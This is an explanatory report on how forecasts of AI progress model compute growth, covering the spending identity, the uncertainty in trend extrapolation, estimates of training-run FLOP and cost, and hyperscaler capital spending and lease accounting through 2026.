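# How forecasts of AI progress model compute growth and frontier capital spending

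## What a compute forecast has to predict

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. People measure it in operations performed or chips available. The unit for operations is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute forecast is an estimate of how much compute one developer, or the whole world, will have in each future year.

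Most quantitative forecasts of AI progress include a forecast of compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI scaling, reports in its running summary *AI scaling* that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better systems. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a forecast around compute. She estimated how much a developer would need to train a "transformative" system, one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and in which year someone could afford that much. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that in her model, affordability depends on the price of a FLOP, how much an organisation would spend on the final training run, and how much more better algorithms can achieve with each FLOP.

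More recent forecasts often start from test results instead. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the system can complete at a stated success rate. Forecasters extend the upward trend in this measure, but they still need a projection of compute, because compute grew fast throughout the years they extrapolate from. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives that if the growth rate of research compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too, assuming that compute, and not researchers' labour, limits progress in algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) allows for more influences. Lowering its projections of the leading developer's compute and workforce moved its date for superhuman coding about a year later.

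### The spending identity

All these projections rest on one identity:

training compute = annual compute spending × price-performance × share that goes to the largest run

Price-performance is the amount of computing power a dollar buys. If a hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on compute and each dollar buys 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, it gets 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that year. A training run that uses a tenth of this takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This calculation holds by definition, so disputes are about its inputs, which are annual spending, price-performance and the share of compute that goes to the run.

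Growth factors multiply, so if spending doubles in a year, price-performance improves by half and the share stays constant, training compute triples (2 × 1.5 × 1). Logarithms turn this product into a sum. In natural logs, 0.69 + 0.41 + 0 = 1.10, which is the log of 3. Forecasters mostly work in logs for this reason, and because steady percentage growth becomes a straight line. Five years of tripling multiplies training compute by 243. If spending stayed flat and price-performance kept improving at the same rate, the five-year factor would be less than 8.

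Epoch AI applied the same arithmetic to past training runs, splitting the growth in compute by physical causes rather than by dollars. From 2018 on, the speed of the chips in a large run grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the training time by 1.53. Epoch calculated each factor's contribution by dividing its log by the sum of the logs. The number of chips contributed the most, at about 40%.

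The spending identity counts training time as part of the share. A run that occupies half of a developer's chips for six months uses a quarter of the developer's compute for the year. If the run lasts twelve months instead, the share doubles with no extra spending. But the share cannot exceed 100%, so a rising share can lift growth for only a few years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten essay that looks back at Cotra's report, treats run length as a separate factor, one that Cotra had left out.

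Many forecasts multiply physical compute by a factor for better algorithms and call the result effective compute. The same essay, using Epoch's figures, puts the growth of physical compute at 3.6 times a year and that of algorithmic efficiency at 3.0 times, or about 10.7 times together. A reader who mistakes a forecast of effective compute for a forecast of chips and data centres will therefore greatly overestimate the hardware within a year or two.

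### Capex, chips, runs and dollars

Capital expenditure (capex) is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. Compute spending is what an AI developer pays in a year to rent or run compute. Suppose a cloud company spends $40 billion once to build a data centre, and a developer rents it for $12 billion a year over five years. The $40 billion is capex, and the $12 billion is the developer's annual compute spending. Adding the two counts the same chips twice. A jump in capex may also not increase compute until the next year or later, when the new data centres open. Capex also covers more than chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected AI capex of nearly $700 billion in 2026 from the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), with part of it going to data-centre leases,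 power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

The compute stock is all AI chips in operation at a given time, while the flow is what buyers add in a year or a quarter. Analysts express both in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak processing speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. By Epoch AI's count, the flow has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6 times in 2023. The stock and the flow can grow at different rates. For example, if the stock is 10 million H100e and buyers add 10 million in each of the next two years, the stock doubles in the first year and grows by half in the second, even though the flow stays the same.

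A developer's total compute covers much more than its largest training run. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power capacity into about 1.7 million H100e, and a developer also uses a fleet of that kind to run experiments and answer users' requests. Whitfill and colleagues count training and experiments as research compute and leave out inference, the running of finished models. The distinction matters for forecasts because a developer can double its fleet, use the added compute to serve more users, and train its next model on no more compute than the last.

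Converting spending into computing power requires knowing prices. To estimate the FLOP that OpenAI's spending bought, Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips the company used, how fully it used them and what it paid, as they acknowledge. For later years, they assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 pace. A chip shortage that raised rental prices would undermine that assumption, because spending would rise and compute would not keep up.

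Counting chips avoids the price problem, but Epoch AI calls operations per second an imperfect proxy because real performance can diverge from specifications. For example, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, the running of models through long tasks of many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. The units are also easy to confuse. H100e measures speed and FLOP measures quantity, much like kilowatts and kilowatt-hours. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of peak for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

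### Exogenous and endogenous growth

Growth is exogenous if the modeller supplies it and nothing in the model can change it, and endogenous if the model calculates it from other quantities in the model. Exogenous growth can vary over time. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, use OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, and then hold growth at its 2029–2030 rate. This path is exogenous because it would be the same however capable the AI systems in the model became. As is common, their model also has an endogenous part, algorithmic progress, which depends on how much compute goes to experiments.

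An exogenous path is easy to inspect and replace. Its weakness is that real spending depends on results. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes developers who plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits and possibly beyond what they can raise themselves. Outside funders have to supply the difference, and they can refuse if they doubt the results. A model with endogenous investment can represent that decision, but the modeller has to assume how investors form their expectations, which is hard to check.

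### Drift, trend lines and shocks

Whatever the source of the growth rate, a forecaster has to decide what follows when a year comes in above or below it. One standard description is the random walk with drift:

log C(t+1) = log C(t) + μ + ε

Here C(t) is compute in year t. The drift, μ, is the average growth per year in logs, and ε is a random shock that averages zero, such as a late factory or a funding boom. Each year starts from where the previous one ended, so a shock stays in the series for good. The alternative is a fixed trend line:

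log C(t) = a + μt + u

The starting level is a, and u is a disturbance that affects only year t, so after a bad year the forecaster expects compute to return to the line the next year. Nau's *Notes on the random walk model* calls the average increase from one period to the next "trend" for the line and "drift" for the random walk. Either model could apply to compute, since a delayed shipment of chips may arrive in full a few months later, but a data centre that loses its funding may never get built.

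Under a random walk, forecast error has two sources. Shocks partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the horizon. An error in the estimate of μ recurs every year, so its effect grows in proportion to the horizon.

If μ is 0.9, compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and over five years the drift adds 4.5 in logs, a factor of 90. If the typical shock (the standard deviation of ε) is 0.3, the shocks add a typical error of 0.3 × √5 = 0.67 over the same period, a factor of about 2. Compute then ends up between 46 and 176 times its starting level roughly two times in three. If the true μ was 0.8, the forecast should have been 55-fold growth, and using 0.9 adds a further error of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in logs.

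| Years ahead | Forecast growth | Typical error from shocks | Error if μ is off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5× | factor of 1.35 | factor of 1.11 |
| 5 | 90× | factor of 1.96 | factor of 1.65 |
| 10 | 8,100× | factor of 2.58 | factor of 2.72 |

With ten years of data, one should expect an error of about 0.1 in μ. *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) gives the variance of the forecast error as hσ²(1 + h/T), where h is the horizon, σ the size of the shocks and T the length of the record. With T = 10, the typical five-year error from the shocks and the error in μ together is 0.82, a factor of 2.3. A factor of two is about nine months of growth while compute grows 2.5 times a year, but it would be more than two years of growth if the rate fell to 35% a year.

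A shock size of 0.3 is within the range that Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured for hardware costs in *How predictable is technological progress?*: 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM memory. Those costs fell by 0.45 to 0.58 a year in logs. But these are unit costs, not quantities of compute. Across the technologies they studied, faster improvement also went with larger shocks, so 0.3 may well be too low for a series that grows by 0.9.

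Farmer and Lafond also tested the random walk on past data. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only six years of data for each forecast. The errors grew with the horizon much as the theory predicts, and the random walk was on average more accurate than a trend line, especially at short range. The simplest version ignored the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs, and it predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones.

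A forecaster who fits a fixed trend to a random walk will be far too sure of the growth rate. Clements and Hendry simulated this case with 100 periods of growth averaging 2.5% each. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.04 percentage points for the growth rate, but the actual spread was 0.51. Fitting a random walk to a true trend line overstates the uncertainty, by a factor of about ten in their simulation. The record of AI compute is short, and it is often impossible to tell from a short record which description is right.

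Many AI forecasts still use a fixed trend and leave out the shocks. Whitfill and colleagues' "trend continues" path for OpenAI is a straight line fitted to the 2018–2025 data, and the projection starts from that line rather than from the company's latest compute. (This doesn't affect their result, which depends only on the slope.) Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for core variables such as the halving time of compute prices. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes this criticism with approval. Other forecasters give the growth rate a range. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses the historical growth of investment in large training runs, between 25.9% and 151.3% a year. Such a range allows for error in estimating μ but not for the shocks, which are the larger source of error for most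 of the first decade in the example above.

Forecasters project compute growth in three ways. Some assume a growth rate, usually based on past growth and often with a ceiling on spending. Others estimate supply from its components, such as chip production and electric power, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does through the end of 2027. A third group models how much investors would spend given what they expect AI to earn.

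## Records of training runs

Forecasters who assume a growth rate for compute usually take it from past training runs. Developers rarely publish how many FLOP a run took, so researchers estimate the figure for each run, choose which runs count as frontier (among the largest of their time), and fit a straight line to the logs of the estimates. The slope of that line gives the growth rate, and it depends on all three steps.

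### Estimating the FLOP of a run

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez set out two ways of estimating a run in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), an analysis also known as *AI and Compute*. When they knew enough about a model's design, they counted its operations. A neural network processes an example by multiplying numbers and adding up the results, so each multiply-add is two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. This triples the total. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, needs 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, and its developers ran 1.2 million images through it 90 times:

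0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

In a standard language model, each parameter (adjustable number) takes part in about one multiply-add per token (a word or part of a word), so the formula becomes 6 × parameters × tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

When they lacked these details, Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33% of peak. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two chips that each peaked at 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. At 33% of peak, this gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost the same as the direct count. But they warned that this method can easily be off by a factor of two, and aimed to estimate each run's compute to within a factor of two or three.

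Errors of this size have little effect on the estimated growth rate when the record is long. If two runs six years apart imply that compute grew 4 times a year, but the estimate for the later run is double the true value, the true growth is 3.6 times a year. With the same error and runs only two years apart, the true growth is 2.8 times a year.

Researchers measure the trend by regressing the base-10 log of training compute on publication date. A slope of 0.7 per year means compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, each year and doubles every 5.2 months.

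### From a 3.4-month doubling to 4–5 times a year

Amodei and Hernandez selected about 15 well-known systems from 2012 to 2018 that had used a lot of compute for their time. The training compute of these systems doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year. They gave no uncertainty interval for this growth rate. OpenAI later added systems from 1959 to 2012, whose training compute had doubled roughly every two years, though it knew their compute only to within an order of magnitude.

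OpenAI thought the fast trend could last several more years. The largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But at this rate of growth, if a run needed $5 million of hardware in 2018 and chips delivered 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, the hardware for one run would cost $1 trillion about six years later. Carey (2018), writing for the research group AI Impacts, warned in July 2018 that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

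The trend had already broken. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have taken more than 500 times as much.

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and split them into three groups. Up to 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months (interval 17.0 to 29.3, from 19 systems). From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months in 72 regular-scale systems (4.3 to 9.0). Sixteen larger systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, formed a separate trend roughly a hundred times higher, with a doubling time of 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1). Fitting a single line to the regular and large systems makes the one-time jump in budgets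 look like steady growth. Sevilla and colleagues attribute OpenAI's much faster rate to this and to OpenAI's small sample.

Their own grouping is also open to question, because they picked the large systems by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. In another of their fits, which covers 19 large systems from 2016 on, the upper end of the interval rises from 17 months to almost 26.

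Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and data up to May 2024. It calls a model notable if it has over 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important or has many users. It defines frontier models as those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
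|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 15, selected by hand | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | none |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 2.5–6.9 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 1.6–2.9 |
| Epoch AI | notable | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Epoch AI | notable | Feb 2022–May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 |
| Epoch AI | ten largest at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
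| Epoch AI | ten largest at release, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |

(The rates for OpenAI and for Sevilla and colleagues are conversions from doubling times. Epoch AI's intervals are 90% intervals.)

Epoch AI used these and other fits to recommend 4–5 times a year as a summary of recent growth and a baseline for forecasts. The interval in the 2022–2024 row is wide, from 1.5 to almost 12 times a year, because that fit covers only two years of data.

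Growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018, and the size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. Including them lowers the estimate of growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, because they raise the level just before the slowdown. The estimate also depends on whether the fitted line may jump at the break as well as change slope. Across the four combinations of these choices, estimates range from 3.3 to 4.8 times a year, or from about 390-fold to 2,500-fold over five years. The number of models in the frontier group matters much less, and Epoch AI found fairly stable growth rates for every size from 1 to 20.

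The start date matters even more for language models. Training compute for all notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017, but they started with less compute than the rest of the field and caught up around 2020. After that, compute for the ten largest grew by a factor of 5.0 a year (3.1–7.3). Extending the 9.5 rate would have overstated growth at the frontier, because that rate includes the catch-up.

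To check growth rates of 4 and 5 times a year, Epoch AI extended them from GPT-3 to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. This gave 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on either side of its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. But the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Data up to June 2020 would have given 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Extending those rates to March 2023 gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range of almost a factor of nine. The range contains the estimate for GPT-4, but it is wide for a forecast less than three years ahead.

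### What a run costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of 41 runs from October 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest at release. A developer still has its chips after a run, so they charged the run only for the value that the hardware lost during it. They assumed that hardware loses value as newer chips deliver more compute per dollar, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 28% in the first year. This gives:

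hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-years of training × 0.32

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip is worth $30,000, including its share of servers and networking, and loses value at a rate of 0.14 × ln 10, or about 0.32, per year. The run uses 2,466 chip-years and costs about $24 million in depreciation, although the hardware is worth $300 million. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the run cost $40 million, including electricity, and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy.

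By this method, the cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% interval 2.0–2.9). Pricing 36 of the runs at cloud rental rates gave costs about twice as high on average, but they grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Leaving out runs on Google's own chips, which Google doesn't sell and whose cost had to be estimated, raised the growth factor to 3.0 a year (2.4–3.7) but left only 22 runs.

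AI chips made up 44% of the average cost, the rest of the servers 29%, networking between servers 17% and electricity 9%. The estimate leaves out data-centre buildings and staff, interest on loans, and training data purchases. It also leaves out experiments and researchers' pay, which Cottier and colleagues estimated separately for four models. Including experiments raised GPT-4's hardware cost from $40 million to $90 million, and pay, including equity, made up 29–49% of the four models' total development costs.

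If costs grow 2.4 times a year, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to that on a single run that year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year. Over five years, costs would grow about 80-fold at the lower rate and about 525-fold at the higher one.

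Dividing the growth of compute by the growth of cost gives the growth in FLOP per dollar. *Trends in AI* has training compute growing 5 times a year, which implies that FLOP per dollar grows 1.4 times a year, close to the 1.49 it gives for AI chips since 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimate that cost grows 2.4 times a year. With compute growth of 4.2, that implies a gain of 1.75, well above the 1.38 they use to calculate depreciation. Part of the gap may arise because the 1.38 figure tracks 32-bit arithmetic, while developers got extra speed by moving to lower precision.

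The cost of a run also differs from the annual compute spending in the spending identity because it already reflects how long the run lasted and how much of the developer's fleet it used. A forecaster who uses the cost of a run in place of annual spending and then multiplies by a rising share counts the same growth twice.

### Longer runs

Part of the growth in training compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3–1.5). For notable models of all kinds, it found growth by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010.

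Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, on a preview version of its website, separates the effect of longer training runs from other sources of compute growth. Its dataset has 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at release. Their training compute grew by a factor of 4.8 per year (90% interval 4.1–5.6). For the 19 models with a known training time, Epoch AI calculated how much compute the same hardware would have supplied in one year. That one-year compute grew by a factor of 3.2 per year (2.3–4.3).

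Over five years, 4.1 times a year compounds to about 1,160-fold growth and 5.6 to about 5,500-fold. The ends of the interval land a factor of 4.8 apart, which is one year of growth at the central rate. At 3.2 times a year, compute grows about 340-fold, far below either end. Whether runs keep getting longer therefore matters more to a five-year forecast than the statistical error in the slope. (The interval also assumes a fixed trend, so it leaves out the lasting shocks of a random walk.)

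The 3.2 figure is rough because it rests on fewer than half of the models. Epoch AI's separate growth rates for chip speed and chip numbers since 2018 multiply to only 2.4 times a year, or 80-fold over five years. Those rates may be too low, because multiplying them by the growth in training time gives 3.65 times a year, while training compute itself grew 4.17 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gaps in the data, which affect different models for each factor.

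Runs can't keep lengthening, because a developer that starts early has to use older chips and algorithms. Suppose a run must end on a fixed date, lasts L years and uses only what was available on its first day. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate g, in natural logs per year, the run's effective compute is proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance. Epoch AI assumes that these improve threefold and 1.35-fold a year, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because estimates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to sixfold a year. On the current trend, frontier runs reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If the limit is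 a full year instead, Epoch AI expects runs to reach it around March 2029.

Once training runs stop getting longer, developers can keep training compute growing at the old rate only by adding computing power faster. They can build larger clusters or spread a run over several clusters, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

### The record since 2025

In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute had grown 5 times a year since 2020, and one of its overviews gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Little recent data supports the figure. The overview lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is undated and partly out of date, since the largest data centre it lists has 700,000 H100e, while the largest in *Trends in AI* has 1.5 million. The ten latest items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which run to 3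 December 2026, cover chips, data centres and company spending but include no new estimate for a training run. No public estimates seem to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew by an average factor of 4.3 a year. If it had grown fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has trained a model at that scale.

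Missing data can also bias the trend. If developers keep their largest runs secret, a slope fitted to the five largest known runs will probably be too low.

A developer's newest model is not always its largest. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more compute to produce each answer. They add that more compute in initial training still helps. But a developer can now improve its models without a record-breaking training run. Epoch AI notes that even in 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

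## Company accounts: capital spending and compute bills

Listed companies have to publish what they spend, although developers can keep the size of a training run secret. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta report capital spending every quarter, and their executives usually forecast their spending for the rest of the year. These accounts are therefore more current than the record of training runs. But the same number of dollars can buy very different amounts of compute, depending on prices, leases and delivery dates.

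### Capex from 2023 to 2026

The table gives capex in billions of dollars by calendar year. The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' results. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its figures are sums of quarterly ones.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | July–September 2026 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 48.1 | 77.7 | 128.3 | 77.3 | 220 |
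| Microsoft | 41.2 | 75.6 | 118.0 | 45.2 | about 170 |
| Meta | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | 149.7 | 245.0 | 409.9 | 208.8 | 720–740 |

Total capex grew by 64% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. At the midpoint of the guidance, it will grow by 78% in 2026. Spending also rose during 2026. If the four companies spent as much in every quarter of 2027 as they did from July to September 2026, their total would be $835 billion, 14% more than in 2026.

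Most of the companies raised their capital spending forecasts during 2026. Alphabet began the year with a forecast of $175–185 billion, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February, and raised it to $195–205 billion in July. Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion. In October, Meta (2026) raised the bottom of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the top at $145 billion. Only Microsoft's forecast fell, from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October, although the company says its plans have not shrunk.

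Amazon will spend well over its 2026 guidance of $220 billion unless its spending drops sharply in the last quarter. Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, so it spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment. About $39 billion of that fell in the last quarter of 2025, which leaves about $172 billion for the first nine months of 2026. To keep to its guidance, Amazon could spend only about $48 billion in the last three months of the year, after spending $77 billion in the third quarter.

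By contrast, Meta's guidance implies record capital spending of $59 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $35 billion in the third, according to a calculation in Freedom Bunker's market commentary *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026).

### Guidance for 2027

By the end of October 2026, none of the four companies had given a figure for 2027 capital spending. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that it would "increase significantly in 2027" and promised details on the next earnings call, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Meta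 no longer gives guidance beyond the current year, according to Freedom Bunker, but its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that winning more users for its new Muse AI would take "significant investment".

*微軟資本支出低於預期！* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Alphabet forecast more than $300 billion in capital spending for 2027. But the only Alphabet statement it quotes is Ashkenazi's, which contains no number. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) also reports only that spending will increase significantly. The $300 billion figure may be an analyst's estimate, so forecasters should not treat it as company guidance.

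The same article wrongly assigns Microsoft's $170 billion first to fiscal 2027 (July 2026 to June 2027) and later to calendar 2027. ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026) gives the period as calendar 2026, and the quarterly figures confirm it. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion, $41 billion and $45.2 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 and expected to spend over $50 billion in the fourth, for a total of just over $168 billion.

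The other two readings don't fit these numbers. The first two quarters of fiscal 2027 come to more than $95 billion, so a total of $170 billion would leave less than $75 billion for the last two quarters, when Hood expected spending to speed up. For calendar 2027, $170 billion would average $42.5 billion a quarter, less than Microsoft spent in July–September 2026.

Differences in fiscal years can distort comparisons between companies even when the years are labeled correctly. Microsoft's capex was $118 billion in calendar 2025 and about $145 billion in fiscal 2026, and will be about $170 billion in calendar 2026. Comparing its fiscal 2026 figure with the other companies' guidance for calendar 2026 therefore understates Microsoft's spending by about $25 billion.

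### What counts as capex

A leased data centre may count as capex, depending on the type of lease. A finance lease works much like buying an asset with borrowed money, and companies often include it in the capex they report. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and companies leave it out of capex. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of an asset's useful life is a finance lease, and companies commonly set the threshold at 75%.

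In July 2026, Microsoft raised the useful life that it assumes for data centres and office buildings from 15 to 25 years. Under the old assumption, a 15-year lease on a new data centre would cover 100% of the building's useful life and count as a finance lease, which is included in capex. Under the new one, the same lease would cover 60% and count as an operating lease, which is not. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026) gives this as the reason Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion. Microsoft did not change which data centres it planned to use.

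CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* reports that Microsoft has signed data-centre leases worth $329.1 billion that have not yet begun, almost twice its capex for 2026. Microsoft's capex does not yet include any of these leases, and it will never include the ones classified as operating leases.

Companies that include finance leases in capex count them differently. Microsoft counts the full value when the lease begins, while Meta counts principal repayments as it makes them. A finance lease worth $10 billion over ten years would add $10 billion to Microsoft's capex in the first year, but only about $1 billion a year to Meta's. Amazon's annual figures are cash payments minus what it receives from asset sales and incentives. The totals in the table therefore combine slightly different measures.

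Microsoft counts equipment as capex when it arrives but may pay for it in a different quarter, so its finance leases and cash payments don't always add up to its capex. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, lists $7.4 billion of finance leases and $39.4 billion of cash payments for the September quarter. Together these exceed that quarter's capex of $45.2 billion.

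Capital spending also includes things that have little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion covers warehouse robots and satellites as well as data centres and chips, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Most of the money goes to AI and Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, but Amazon gives no exact split.

Microsoft's accounts are more informative because they separate short-lived assets, mainly processors and other server hardware, from long-lived ones such as buildings. 聯合新聞網 reports that short-lived assets made up about 75% of capex in the September quarter, up from 50% a year earlier. Total capex rose 30%, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion, while spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to about $34 billion. A forecaster who used total capex to estimate Microsoft's purchases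 of computing hardware would have missed most of the increase.

This shift can't last long, because short-lived assets can't exceed 100% of capex and the hardware needs buildings. Microsoft may be filling data centres it paid for in earlier years, or moving into leased ones that its capex no longer includes.

### Rented capacity and late deliveries

Hyperscalers also rent compute from other companies. Microsoft is a large customer of CoreWeave and last year signed a contract worth almost $20 billion with Nebius. Both are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. According to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Alphabet's managers told analysts in July that they would use outside capacity, such as SpaceX's, to serve large customers until Alphabet's own was ready. Amazon lists Meta among its new cloud customers, and the chips Meta rents from Amazon are part of Amazon's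 capex.

Alphabet also sells TPUs, chips it designs itself. It records the TPUs it makes for sale as inventory rather than capex, so they count as capex only if the buyer records them that way. IBTimes UK notes that building up this inventory reduced Alphabet's operating cash flow in the September quarter.

Adding up every company's capex can therefore miss some chips and count others twice. Microsoft's September quarter is an example of double counting. Its capex was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of $50 billion, because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. Late delivery could reduce Microsoft's capex only if Microsoft counts at least some of these supply contracts as capex. The supplier also counts the chips it bought as capex.

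Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) reports that the delayed contracts were for "GPU-as-a-Service", in which a supplier rents out access to AI chips. Microsoft now expects the missing capacity in the first half of 2027, which is why it cut its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. If the chips arrive then, the shortfall is a temporary disturbance around a trend line, and a random walk would be the wrong model for it. One quarter's delay isn't enough to tell whether they will. Mint also mentions electricity shortages and local opposition to data centres as wider problems, which may last longer than a late shipment.

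Weak demand does not seem to have been the cause. Hood said that customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply, and revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew by 48%. CoreWeave and Nebius shares both fell by about 5% after the announcement, and the investors who sold them also seem to have read it as a problem with suppliers.

### Higher prices for the same compute

Higher component prices accounted for part of the growth in capex in 2026. In April, Hood attributed $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft then planned to spend to higher prices for chips and other parts (The Standard, *Microsoft expects strong cloud business growth, plans record capital spending*, 2026). Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion in July, citing memory chip costs as the main reason. Meta also attributed much of an increase in its 2026 guidance to component prices.

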